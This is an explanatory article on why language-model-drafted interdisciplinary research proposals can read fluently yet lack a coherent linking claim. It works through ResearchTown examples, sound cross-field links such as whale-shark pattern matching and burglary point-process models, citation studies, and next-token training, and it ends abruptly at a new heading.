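# Why cross-disciplinary research proposals written by language models can be fluent but scientifically incoherent

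## What does a fluent but incoherent proposal look like?

A language model (LLM) is a system trained to predict text. It writes one piece of text at a time, each based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Scientists also use these models to draft research proposals, in which a researcher poses a question, argues that it matters and describes how to answer it.

Fluency is how well a text reads. It covers grammar, order, tone, and whether the text uses a field's vocabulary the way people in that field do. A reader can judge most of this without knowing whether anything in the text is true.

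A proposal that joins two fields needs a linking claim, which states how something in one field bears on something in the other. For example, a historian might use botany to date a medieval barn. The linking claim is that a tree adds one ring a year, wide in good years and narrow in bad ones, so the pattern of rings in a beam shows when the tree grew. Without this claim, the proposal could still be fluent, but nothing would connect its botany to its architecture.

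Here, "incoherent" means only that a proposal's linking claim is missing, undefined or contradicted by what is known in either field. Every sentence in such a proposal may be grammatical, and many may be true.

The clearest published examples come from ResearchTown, a program that simulates a community of researchers. In *RESEARCHTOWN*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o-mini (the 18 July 2024 version), play several researchers. Each simulated researcher read a set of abstracts and drafted a proposal, and the model then merged the drafts. Most of their tests concern ordinary machine-learning papers, but for ten further cases they mixed researchers and papers from fields that are rarely combined. They printed these ten proposals in full, with a short comment on each. All ten answer the same five questions: what the problem is, why it is interesting and important, why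 it is hard, why nobody has solved it before, and what the approach and expected results are.

### Shrubs and star positions

One of the ten proposals started from two astronomers, three criminologists and two biologists, with eight papers between them. Its research question was how machine learning and genomics could "enhance astrometric calibration of celestial measurements by identifying genetic markers" in *Viburnum*.

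Astrometry is the measurement of the positions, distances and motions of stars, and calibrating it means finding and removing the errors that the instrument introduces. *Viburnum* is a genus of about 160 species of shrubs and small trees, and *Comparative Plastome Analysis of Two Viburnum Species from East Asian Islands* describes it as a useful group for studying how plants diversify and how their traits evolve. A genetic marker is a recognisable piece of DNA that differs between individuals or species. Botanists read markers from leaves. *A set of SSR markers to characterize genetic diversity* reports tests of 49 known markers on leaf samples from 46 *Viburnum* species. The markers in the ResearchTown proposal are supposed to be associated with adaptive traits, which help a plant cope with stress from its surroundings.

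The question connects the DNA of a shrub to the accuracy of a star map. This connection is plainly odd when stated directly, but the five answers make it look much less odd.

The answer on importance proposes a framework that "correlates genetic adaptations in plant species with celestial mapping precision". It presents this link as something to develop, but no sentence gives a reason to think the link exists. After that come a true remark, that astrometric calibration is crucial for accurate measurement in astrophysics and navigation, and a harmless hope that the study will encourage geneticists and astronomers to work together.

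The answer on difficulty is the most convincing of the five. Genomic data are noisy and incomplete and have a great many variables, so an algorithm can easily overfit (learn accidents of the sample instead of real patterns). Environmental stress takes many forms, which makes it hard to tie one marker to one trait. A plant geneticist could have written both points. The answer then describes checking that the genomic data reflect "phenotypic adaptations observed in response to celestial measurements" as "a significant technical challenge". Taken literally, this means that measuring the stars causes shrubs to change their form, yet the sentence reads as smoothly as the ones around it.

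In the answer on earlier work, the model writes that researchers have studied either plant genomes or celestial calibration but have seldom combined the two, and that nobody has an integrated dataset. This is also true, but the model presents the absence as a gap in knowledge. A dataset may not exist because nobody has a use for it, as with one that combines dentists' fees and ocean tides.

The last answer sets out a method in four steps:

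1. Collect genomic data from various *Viburnum* species, sampling across different habitats.
2. Apply machine-learning algorithms (random forests and gradient boosting, two standard ways of combining many decision trees) suited to data of this kind.
3. Correlate the genetic markers with systematic errors in astrometric measurements.
4. Validate the findings with cross-validation and permutation tests.

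Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary plant genetics, and the tests in step 4 are ordinary statistics. Step 3 carries the whole proposal, and nobody could carry it out, because a correlation needs pairs. The usual coefficient for *n* pairs is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are two measurements of the same thing *i*, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. The thing might be a person, with a height and a weight, or a year, with a rainfall and a harvest. Statisticians call it the unit of observation. In step 3, $x_i$ would be a marker in plant *i* and $y_i$ would be the position error of star *i*. Plant 12 and star 12 have nothing in common except the number 12. Renumber the stars and *r* changes. The formula has no correct input, so the correlation is undefined.

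The permutation test in step 4 might not catch this. It shuffles one column of the data many times and compares the real pairing with the shuffled ones. If the real pairing gives a much stronger correlation than almost all the shuffles, the correlation is probably not due to chance. But if an analyst pairs plants with stars arbitrarily, the "real" pairing is itself a shuffle, and it will look significant at the 5% level about 5% of the time. With 10,000 markers, about 500 would pass, and a careless analyst could mistake them for *Viburnum* genes linked to star positions. The stated purpose of step 4 is also only to check that the markers go with adaptive traits, which is a question about plants. The proposal contains no test of its claim that the plants and stars are linked.

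A reader could try to supply the missing unit of observation by measuring the plant and the telescope on the same dates. But a DNA marker in a given plant is the same in March as in September, so every $x_i$ equals $\bar x$ and the formula divides by zero. Replacing the marker with leaf growth might well produce a large *r*, because leaf growth and the telescope's surroundings both follow a yearly cycle. The correlation would still be useless for calibration because of how the errors arise.

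### Where errors in star positions come from

Gaia, a space telescope of the European Space Agency (ESA), is the most obvious candidate for the source of the "celestial mapping datasets" in step 3, because the eight input papers included a summary of its third data release. Gaia scanned the sky for almost 11 years and measured about two billion objects, according to DLR's *Gaia space telescope produces largest star catalogue to date* (2026). Its fourth data release covers the first 66 months of observations and came out on 2 December 2026, according to Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026).

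The processing behind these catalogues is public. *Gaia Early Data Release 3* (Lindegren, Klioner and colleagues, 2020) describes it for an earlier release. Software first groups detections of the same star, then fits an expected image shape to each detection to locate the image on the detector. Finally, it solves one large least-squares problem, finding the values with the smallest total squared mismatch with the observations. The unknowns are the satellite's orientation, the instrument's calibration, and five numbers for each star: two for position, two for motion across the sky, and one for parallax, the small yearly shift from which astronomers calculate distance. About 14.3 million well-behaved sources anchor the solution.

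Errors can enter at each of these stages. If the expected image shape is slightly wrong, the fitted location shifts. Real optics produce lopsided images, and the centre of a lopsided image depends on the star's colour, so a red star and a blue star in the same place appear to be in slightly different places. Lindegren and colleagues correct for this when they have a reliable colour. They had none for about two thirds of the sources in that release, so for those the software assumed a default colour and estimated the true one as a sixth unknown. An error in the satellite's orientation also causes an error in position, because the software uses the orientation to convert the time of a detection into a place on the sky.

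The most instructive error involves the basic angle, the angle between the two directions in which Gaia observed at once. Gaia's distances depend on this angle staying steady or on its changes being known. *Impact of basic angle variations on the parallax zero point* (Butkevich et al., 2017) examines what happens when the angle varies with the satellite's orientation to the Sun. Certain variations shift all parallaxes together, and no analysis of the star observations alone can distinguish such a variation from a shift in the parallaxes themselves. According to *Microarcsecond Astrometry* (2021), a variation in step with the satellite's spin shifts every parallax by about 0.87 $a_1$, where $a_1$ measures the size of the variation.

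Astrometric calibration needs information from outside the star data, so a proposal that brought in an independent source would meet a real need, as long as the information was about the angle. Gaia carried a device to monitor the angle, and Butkevich and colleagues also point to quasars, galaxy cores so distant that their parallax should be practically zero, as a check on the result. According to ESA's *Expected Science Performance for the nominal and the extended mission*, the goal is to use the monitoring data to hold systematic effects to one microarcsecond in the fifth release.

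ESA's own summaries of parallax errors deal with the spacecraft, the software and the star. A set of ESA slides gives an equation for a star's expected parallax error with five terms: a safety margin, a factor for the geometry of the scanning, the error in locating a single image, the remaining calibration error, and the number of detections. ESA's list of *Gaia DR4 papers* includes one on the basic angle monitor and one that offers a tentative recipe for parallax bias based on a star's brightness, colour and position. A shrub's DNA is not in the path of the starlight and does not bend the telescope. The linking claim would therefore fail even with a common unit of observation, because it contradicts what astronomers know about the errors in their measurements.

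Yu and colleagues comment that the proposal "heavily leans on terminology accumulation", their phrase for joining the terms of several fields without a relation between them. They attribute this to the conceptual gap between the three fields. Their description is accurate but a little mild, because the proposal also makes the definite and incorrect claim that plant markers can correct star positions.

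### Other kinds of failure

The table lists all ten proposals. "NLP" stands for natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language.

| Fields supplied | Subject of the proposal | Comment by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NLP, astronomy | Changes in writing style, with models of stellar motion | Creative |
| NLP, criminology | Speech translation for communities affected by mass incarceration | Creative |
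| NLP, biology | Training data of language models, with models of genealogy | Description only, no criticism |
| Computer systems, biology | Crop breeding and networks of farm sensors | At risk from "excessive terminologies" |
| Mathematics, criminology | A numerical method for equations with random noise | Mostly mathematics, minimal criminology |
| NLP, mathematics, criminology | Social networks in child welfare | Practicability in question |
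| Computer systems, criminology, biology | Hidden social ties in marginalised communities | Description only, no criticism |
| NLP, criminology, biology | A platform against online abuse | Novel |
| Astronomy, criminology, biology | *Viburnum* and star positions | Terminology accumulation |
| NLP, astronomy, criminology, biology | Coded political language and white dwarfs | "Incoherent mix of terms" |

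In the body of their paper, Yu and colleagues use the proposal at the bottom of the table to illustrate failure. Its research question is how coded language in politics influences societal biases, and how a Bayesian hierarchical model could analyse the effect "while simultaneously addressing observational biases in white dwarf population studies". White dwarfs are the dense remnants of stars like the Sun. Each half is a reasonable topic. People study coded political language, and astronomers worry that their surveys catch some white dwarfs more easily than others.

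Two things hold the halves together, and neither is a linking claim. One is the word "bias", which means prejudice in the first half and skewed sampling in the second. The other is the statistical model. A Bayesian hierarchical model is useful when several groups of data have something in common, such as pupils in different schools, because what one group shows can then sharpen the estimates for another. Call the language data *x* with unknowns $\theta$, and the star data *y* with unknowns $\phi$. If nothing connects the two, the joint analysis splits into a product:

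$$p(\theta,\phi\mid x,y)=p(\theta\mid x)\,p(\phi\mid y)$$

This proposal contains two separate studies. Neither the linguist's work on the speeches nor the astronomer's work on the stars would inform the other. The proposed measures of success are also separate, with one for public sentiment and another for the properties of white dwarfs. The *Viburnum* proposal has a false linking claim, but this one has no linking claim. In a way, that makes it easier to repair, since one could split it into two studies and keep both.

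The child-welfare proposal goes wrong more quietly. Its question is how to use Fisher information, within stochastic partial differential equations, to model the social networks around child-welfare interventions. Both are real and useful pieces of mathematics. Fisher information measures how much data can reveal about an unknown quantity $\theta$:

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(X;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

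Calculating it requires knowing what the data *X* are, what $\theta$ is, and what probability *p* the model assigns to the data for each value of $\theta$. A stochastic partial differential equation describes a quantity, such as temperature along a metal rod, that changes over time and space under random disturbance. Writing one down requires knowing which quantity and which space. The proposal specifies none of this. A social network is a set of people and the ties between them, and there is no obvious way to assign those people positions in space. The proposal lists "defining appropriate metrics to quantify uncertainty and variability in the network dynamics" as part of its method, which leaves the missing definitions for later.

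This linking claim can't yet be judged true or false, because the proposal doesn't state how the mathematics maps to its object. Mathematicians do sometimes replace a very large network with a continuous approximation, and perhaps someone could do that here. Yu and colleagues question the practicability of the idea because of its "heavy reliance on complex mathematical frameworks", but the problem seems to be the mathematics' missing connection to the families, not its complexity.

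The crop-breeding proposal uses an undefined term where it should explain how its two goals connect. Its research question is how one framework could improve both the breeding of climate-resilient crops and communication between sensors on farms. A sensible proposal could have linked the two fields through data, since sensors record growing conditions and breeders want to know which plants do well in which conditions. Instead, the model wrote that the novelty lies in combining genealogical insights with "soft-hard functions (SHFs)" to produce a framework that serves both breeding and communication. The phrase appears in the answer on earlier work and again in the method, but neither passage defines it. None of the seven input papers has it in the title. It may come from the publications of one of the simulated researchers, or the model may have made it up, and the proposal gives no way to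 tell.

The position of "soft-hard functions" matters more than its origin, because the phrase is all that connects genealogies with sensor networks in the sentence on novelty. The abbreviation in brackets makes the problem worse by making the phrase look like an established term, since authors normally abbreviate terms that readers can look up. A plant breeder may well assume that it comes from computing, and a computer scientist that it comes from plant breeding. Yu and colleagues comment that the idea "risks being overshadowed by excessive terminologies", but they don't single out this phrase.

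In the remaining kind of failure, one field disappears from the proposal. One run included four mathematics researchers and three criminology researchers, and it produced a plan to solve stochastic partial differential equations with the help of Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. The plan's five answers mention physics, finance, engineering, turbulence and phase transitions, but not crime. Yu and colleagues write of "minimal incorporation of criminology insights" and explain that the two fields are too far apart. Criminology also disappeared from the *Viburnum* proposal, although it had supplied three of the seven researchers and two of the eight papers.

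A proposal that drops one of the requested fields is not necessarily incoherent, because there is no link between fields to get wrong. If a user asks for a proposal combining mathematics and criminology and gets only a plan for solving equations, the plan may be good or bad numerical analysis, but it doesn't fulfill the request. The user would have to notice that criminology is missing.

Yu and colleagues think some pairings are promising, particularly NLP with astronomy and NLP with criminology, which the literature has rarely explored. They attribute the failures to runs that combine "too many disparate domains". The ten cases in the table fit that explanation only loosely. The comments include reservations about two of the five two-field proposals, two of the four three-field proposals, and the single four-field proposal. The two three-field proposals that escaped criticism, on hidden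 social ties and online abuse, each had two biology researchers and three biology papers as input, but neither contains any biology. They read as coherent social research partly because they left out the field that was hard to connect.

Ten examples can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. All ten also come from one small model from July 2024. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 too, but reported their results only on the benchmark of ordinary machine-learning papers, not on cross-field proposals. The ten texts are therefore no evidence about how a model from late 2026 would handle a proposal combining shrubs and stars.

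## What makes a link between two distant fields sound?

Scientists often connect distant fields, usually in one of four ways, each of which needs its own evidence. A process in one field may cause something in the other. The two fields may use the same data or instruments. The same mathematics may describe the objects they study. Finally, a technique from one field may work on data from the other (method transfer).

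A causal link needs a mechanism, and each step must work under the conditions in which the proposal applies it. *Cross-disciplinary research in astronomy* (Feigelson, 2009) describes an example. Dusty galaxies emit infrared light in a pattern that resembles the spectrum of car exhaust, which suggested that space contains polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), flat carbon molecules that also occur in soot. A chemist who studied soot objected that hydrogen suppresses the formation of PAHs at the usual soot-forming temperatures, above 1,400 kelvin. The chemist then found that PAHs can form in hydrogen-rich gas, but only between about 900 and 1,100 kelvin. The winds of carbon-rich red giant stars are therefore a likely source.

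Feigelson also reproduces a much older table of links that have no mechanism. The 16th-century physician Paracelsus paired each planet with a metal and an organ, such as Saturn with lead and the spleen, and Venus with copper and the kidneys. In his scheme, a planet's position could cause a disease and the right metal might cure it. The table looks orderly and has no gaps.

A link based on shared data needs a common unit of observation, which the *Viburnum* proposal lacked. Meteorites provide one for geology and astronomy, because a geologist can measure the isotopes in a single grain and an astronomer can trace that same grain to the atmosphere of a red giant. A link based on a shared instrument only requires the instrument to respond to the quantity that researchers in the new field want to measure. For example, astronomers can use light detectors that owe a lot to military technology without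 assuming that military research explains anything about galaxies.

A link based on shared mathematics is sound only if every symbol in the equation has a definite meaning in both fields and the equation's assumptions hold in both. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) covers a family of models that researchers apply to earthquakes, infectious disease and crime. In all three, one event can make further events nearby more likely.

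Method transfer doesn't require the two subjects to resemble each other, as long as the new data meet the technique's assumptions. Medical studies often end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only a lower limit on those patients' survival times. Astronomers often have only an upper limit on a source's brightness because it was too faint to detect. Feigelson reports that survival analysis, a set of techniques for the medical problem, also works on the astronomical one. It didn't fit completely, because measurement errors in astronomy differ between observations and some sources are missing from a survey altogether. Statisticians had little experience with data that had missing sources, so astronomers made much of the progress themselves.

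### What an analogy carries across

Shared mathematics and method transfer both depend on matching the objects of one field to those of another. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that people understand such a match, or analogy, as a claim that a structure of relations from one domain (the base) also applies in another (the target).

Gentner distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(*x*), and a relation connects two or more, as in COLLIDE(*x*, *y*). A higher-order relation connects other relations. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(*x*, *y*), STRIKE(*y*, *z*)] means that *x* hit *y* and so made *y* hit *z*. Someone who hears an analogy pairs each object $b_i$ in the base with an object $t_i$ in the target, and then follows three rules:

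1. Drop the attributes of $b_i$.
2. Try to keep the relations, so that $R(b_i,b_j)$ becomes $R(t_i,t_j)$.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

Gentner's main example is "the atom is like the solar system". The nucleus takes the place of the sun, and an electron takes the place of a planet. The sun is yellow, but that is an attribute, and nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. The sun attracts the planet and outweighs it, and the planet revolves around the sun. These relations carry over. The sun is also hotter than the planet, which is a relation too, but people leave it behind because temperature has no role in the system that connects the others. That system is a force law with the same form in both domains:

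$$F_{\text{gravity}}=\frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2}\qquad\qquad F_{\text{electric}}=\frac{k\,q_n q_e}{R^2}$$

Here *R* is the distance between the two objects, $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $q_n$ and $q_e$ are the sizes of the charges on the nucleus and the electron, and *G* and *k* are constants.

"A sunflower looks like the sun" transfers attributes but no relations, so Gentner calls it a mere appearance match. "Coffee is like the solar system" transfers almost nothing, so Gentner calls it an anomaly. The proposal on political language and white dwarfs transfers less than the sunflower comparison, since its two halves shared only the word "bias".

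The theory describes how people interpret an analogy, not whether the analogy is true. The relations in the solar system mapped neatly onto the atom, but physicists gave up the planetary picture because, under classical physics, an orbiting electron would radiate its energy away and spiral into the nucleus. A good match gives a researcher a definite hypothesis, which still has to be tested.

### Stars and whale sharks

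Arzoumanian, Holmberg and Norman (2005), in *An Astronomical Pattern-Matching Algorithm for Automated Identification of Whale Sharks (Rhincodon typus)*, linked astronomy to ecology by transferring a method. Biologists know little about how many whale sharks there are. To estimate a population, they need to recognise sharks they have seen before, but a plastic tag typically lasts less than a year. Each shark also has a distinctive pattern of pale spots behind its gills, which seems to stay the same for years.

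Norman had been comparing photographs of these spots by eye. According to NASA, Holmberg asked a friend, the astrophysicist Arzoumanian, to help automate the work, and the two came across an algorithm for matching star images. E. J. Groth had published it in 1986.

Groth's problem was to decide which points in a new image are the same stars as those in a catalogue, when the new image may be enlarged, rotated or mirrored. The algorithm starts from two lists of (*x*, *y*) positions:

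1. In each list, form a triangle from every set of three points. A list of *n* points gives *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triangles, so 20 points give 1,140.
2. Describe the shape of each triangle with two numbers: *R*, the longest side divided by the shortest, and *C*, the cosine of the angle between those sides. Enlarging, rotating or mirroring the image changes neither.
3. Pair up triangles from the two lists if their values of *R* and *C* agree within the measurement error.
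4. Compare the sizes of the paired triangles. If both images show the same stars, the true pairs all have the same magnification, while accidental pairs have all sorts. Discard the outliers.
5. Let each remaining pair of triangles count as one vote for each of its three pairs of corners. Two points that collect many votes together are probably the same star.
6. Repeat the procedure with only the matched points.

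In the new use, spots replace stars, a photograph of the shark's flank replaces the image of the sky, and a library of earlier photographs replaces the catalogue. These steps use only positions, so no other property of stars needs a counterpart in sharks. Some of the assumptions about those positions fail for sharks, and Arzoumanian and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to account for this.

| Assumption | For stars | For whale sharks | Adjustment |
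|---|---|---|---|
| Points keep their relative positions | Very nearly true | Apparently true for years | None |
| Images differ only in scale, rotation and mirroring | Very nearly true | False if the camera is at an angle or the body curves | Allow a larger position error and drop the largest triangles |
| Few triangles match by accident | Usually true | Often false, because spots line up in arcs | Drop triangles that are almost flat |
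| The rotation between images is unknown | Often true | False, because an operator levels each photograph | Reject pairs of triangles rotated by more than 10° |

The researchers tested the program on 27 pairs of photographs that people had already matched by eye. It matched 25 pairs correctly, 21 with a high score and four with a moderate one. Both misses involved the assumptions that had needed adjustment. In one, the photograph was taken at an angle, and in the other, the spots formed a loose grid, which contains many similar triangles. The success rate may be slightly too high, because the researchers had chosen some of the program's settings by looking at matches they already knew.

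A second result doesn't have that problem. The program's searches led to 111 matches between shark photographs that nobody had connected before. People checked the top candidates by comparing spots and other marks, such as scars. Of the 111 matches, 96 had at least a moderate score. Some of the program's matches joined photographs taken as much as eight years apart. The 111 matches don't show how many pairs the program missed, but they do show that it found repeat sightings its makers didn't know about.

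### Earthquakes and burglaries

*Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) connected criminology to seismology through statistics. An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. A burglary does too, because burglars learn where the easy targets are and go back to the same house or its neighbours. The researchers plotted the times between earthquakes within 110 kilometres of each other in Southern California, and between burglaries within 200 metres of each other in Los Angeles, and found a spike at short times in both plots.

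The causes have nothing in common, since rock doesn't learn which houses have weak locks. The two fields share a pattern in which some events happen independently and others follow from earlier events. The model for burglary is

$$\lambda(t,x,y)=\nu(t)\,\mu(x,y)+\sum_{k:\,t_k<t} g(t-t_k,\;x-x_k,\;y-y_k)$$

and its terms have these meanings:

- $\lambda(t,x,y)$, the intensity, is the expected rate of burglaries at time *t* and place (*x*, *y*), given all the burglaries so far.
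- $\mu(x,y)$ is the background rate at each place. It is higher where there are more homes or easier targets.
- $\nu(t)$ makes the background rise and fall over time across the whole area, for example between weekdays and weekends.
- $t_k$, $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the time and place of an earlier burglary *k*.
- $g$, the triggering function, is the extra risk that burglary *k* adds at a given distance and delay. The sum adds up this risk over all earlier burglaries.

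The researchers changed the earthquake model in several ways. In seismology *g* also depends on magnitude, because a large earthquake causes more aftershocks, but burglaries have no magnitude, so they left magnitude out. They added $\nu(t)$ to let the background rate vary over time, since the seismologists' rate is constant. They also estimated the shape of *g* from the burglaries instead of borrowing the seismologists' formula, which had taken decades to refine.

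This estimate has a circular look, because it requires knowing which burglaries triggered which others, and no police file contains that. The researchers began with a guess and improved it in rounds. Given a current estimate of the model, the probability that burglary *i* belongs to the background is

$$p_{ii}=\frac{\nu(t_i)\,\mu(x_i,y_i)}{\lambda(t_i,x_i,y_i)}$$

and the probability that an earlier burglary triggered it is that burglary's share of the same total. If the background contributes 0.03 to the intensity and one earlier burglary contributes 0.01, the probabilities are 75% and 25%. The program draws a sample using these probabilities, re-estimates $\nu$, $\mu$ and *g* from it, updates the probabilities, and continues until they settle.

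The data were 5,376 residential burglaries reported in 2004 and 2005 in an 18-by-18-kilometre area of the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. The model attributed 706 of them, or 13.1%, to an earlier burglary. About 63% of these were at the same house as the earlier one. Most of the direct extra risk stayed within 50 to 100 metres. The extra risk was highest in the first day or two, with a smaller bump at about seven days, perhaps because burglars or their victims keep weekly routines.

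To test the model's predictions, the researchers divided the area into cells of 200 by 200 metres. On each day of 2005, the model ranked the cells by risk using only burglaries up to that day, and the researchers counted how many of the next day's burglaries fell in the top cells. They compared the model with a prospective hotspot map, an existing method that adds up recent burglaries using a fixed formula for how risk fades. With 10% of the cells flagged, the model's cells contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries (25%) and the hotspot map's contained 547 (21%). Cells flagged at random would contain about 10%.

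That is a real improvement, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the aftershock idea. Mohler and colleagues attribute the difference to the background rate, which the hotspot map lacks. Tuning the map to catch as many burglaries as possible gave it a 39-week memory, which made it much more like a map of background risk. It still did worse than the model, so the triggering term may well have helped. Comparing the model with the same model minus *g* would have tested this more directly.

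The two terms are also hard to separate statistically. A row of houses with bad locks will have repeated burglaries even if no burglar ever returns, and a model that leaves out the locks may attribute the repeats to triggering. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) adds features of places to the burglary model and shows that their effects are generally confused with those of repeat crimes unless one model estimates both together. Even then, some confusion remains if a relevant feature is missing from the data.

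Critics of crime forecasting also object to the records it relies on. Police can record only the crimes they know of, which depend partly on where they look. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, but police record 80 in the first and only 40 in the second. A model that learns from these records will estimate twice as much risk in the first district. If police then send more patrols there and record still more crime, the next forecast will be further off. The predictive test can't detect this bias, because the 2,627 burglaries used to check the forecasts came from the same records.

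The problem is arguably smaller for burglary than for drug possession, because a burgled household usually calls the police itself, while possession mostly comes to light when an officer searches someone. But some burglary victims don't call, and they may be more common in some neighbourhoods than in others. Biased records can bias the model's forecasts without making its link with seismology incoherent, since the model's terms all have a meaning in criminology.

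### Fish oil and cold fingers

Some causal links run through a third thing that both fields have studied separately. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for such links in medical journals. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the basic pattern, in which one group of articles shows that *A* affects *B* and another shows that *B* affects *C*. If the two groups never cite each other, perhaps nobody has noticed that *A* might affect *C*.

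Swanson's best-known case, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold restricts blood flow to the fingers. *EpiphaNet* recounts the search. Articles on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. Swanson then searched the literature on blood for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. The chain ran from fish oil (*A*) to blood viscosity (*B*) to Raynaud's (*C*).

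Each step had published evidence behind it, but the whole chain was still a hypothesis. Thick blood could be a result of the disease rather than a cause, or the effect of fish oil could be too small to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser write that the aim is to point out an association "that may be worth investigating", not to prove the link. Another of their cases shows why a chain like this needs testing. Clinical evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect chain suggested that it might make patients' thinking worse, so at least one of these accounts was incomplete.

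*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

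Swanson and Smalheiser count the case as a successful prediction, as people often do, but the later evidence is weaker. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled randomised trials by type of treatment, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant differences for the nutritional supplements studied. Most of the trials were old and of poor quality, so the question is still fairly open. Whether or not fish oil works, Swanson's link was sound in the sense that matters for a proposal, because doctors could use it to justify a trial and decide what to measure.

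### Does distance itself do harm?

Distance alone can't be what ruins a proposal, since stars and sharks are about as far apart as stars and shrubs. Large citation studies also suggest this. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) analysed 17.9 million papers. For each paper, it calculated whether each pair of journals in the reference list occurred together more or less often than chance would predict. It called a paper conventional if its median pair was more common than that of most papers, and novel if its most unusual pairs, measured at the 10th percentile, were rarer than chance would predict. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

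| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly very conventional pairs | 9.11% hits | 5.82% hits |
| Less conventional pairs | 5.33% hits | 2.05% hits |

The most successful papers had a few unusual combinations inside a large body of conventional work. Papers with unusual combinations but no conventional base did little better than the overall average of 5%. The whale shark study is similar to the successful papers in that it borrowed one surprising method, Groth's algorithm, and otherwise used ordinary methods for identifying animals from photographs.

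Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, instead built a model to predict which keywords and cited journals would appear together, using data from tens of millions of papers and patents. Work with combinations the model rated as unlikely was more likely to reach the top 10% by citations. An earlier preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), reports that most of the surprising successes came from scientists in one domain who solved problems in a distant one, and fewer came from interdisciplinary careers and mixed teams. Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, examined 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers by the pairs of subdisciplines they cite. For 69.9% of the pairs, papers that cited both sides had a higher impact, and only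 3.3% of the pairs were classed as "lose-lose".

Citations measure attention more than truth, and all of these studies share a selection problem. They could only count combinations that somebody had thought worth pursuing and, for the papers, that a journal had accepted. A researcher who wonders whether shrubs could calibrate a telescope will normally drop the idea quickly, so it never enters the data. The high success rates therefore apply to distant combinations that people had already screened, and they provide very little evidence about combinations that a program assembles on request.

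## Why does a language model write the proposal when no link exists?

A language model writes by repeating one calculation. It works with tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones:

1. Split the text so far, including the user's request, into tokens.
2. Give every token in the vocabulary a score $z_i$ for how well it would follow.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.
4. Pick a token and add it to the text.
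5. Start again, and stop on picking a token that marks the end.

The usual formula for step 3 is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the model always picks the top token. Yu and colleagues set it to 0 for ResearchTown, so the *Viburnum* proposal was not an unlucky draw. At every step, the model took the token it rated most probable.

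The scores come from training on a huge amount of text. For a training text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The training loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token the writer wrote next. Suppose a text says that a historian dated a beam by its "rings". That token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

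The formula contains no term for whether the sentence is true. Truth still matters indirectly, because a lot of published text is accurate and a model that has learned some astronomy will predict astronomy papers better than one that hasn't. Next-token training can therefore teach a model a great deal. But it rewards probable continuations, and a continuation can be probable even if the things it names have no real connection. Many texts show how a research proposal continues after "How can machine learning be integrated with", but probably none discusses how shrub DNA affects a telescope, so the model has plenty of guidance on form and little on substance. This explanation is inferred from the training objective, and nobody seems to have tested it on research proposals.

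### Agreement about things that don't exist

There is good evidence that language models share a sense of what is plausible even when no correct answer exists. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models invent multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. For example, one question asks which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". The model that invented each question also named a "correct" answer. Other models then answered the question in a fresh session, with the four options shuffled.

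When the models answered a question, they chose the intended option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In a second version, the inventing model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its concept and then based a question on that paragraph. The answering models chose the intended option 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

Part of this comes from ordinary test-taking clues. For most of the models, the intended answer to a paragraph-based question was the longest option more than half the time. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and scored about 35% and 55%, well above chance but far below the models. The models were not using knowledge of the Peterson interaction.

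The paragraph also made models less likely to object. Claude 3 Opus, the most reluctant model, answered 44% of the questions that models had invented directly, but 87% of those based on a paragraph. Perhaps more detailed inventions look more like the real textbooks in the training data. A five-part research proposal is a very detailed invention, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test proposals.

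### From papers to a proposal

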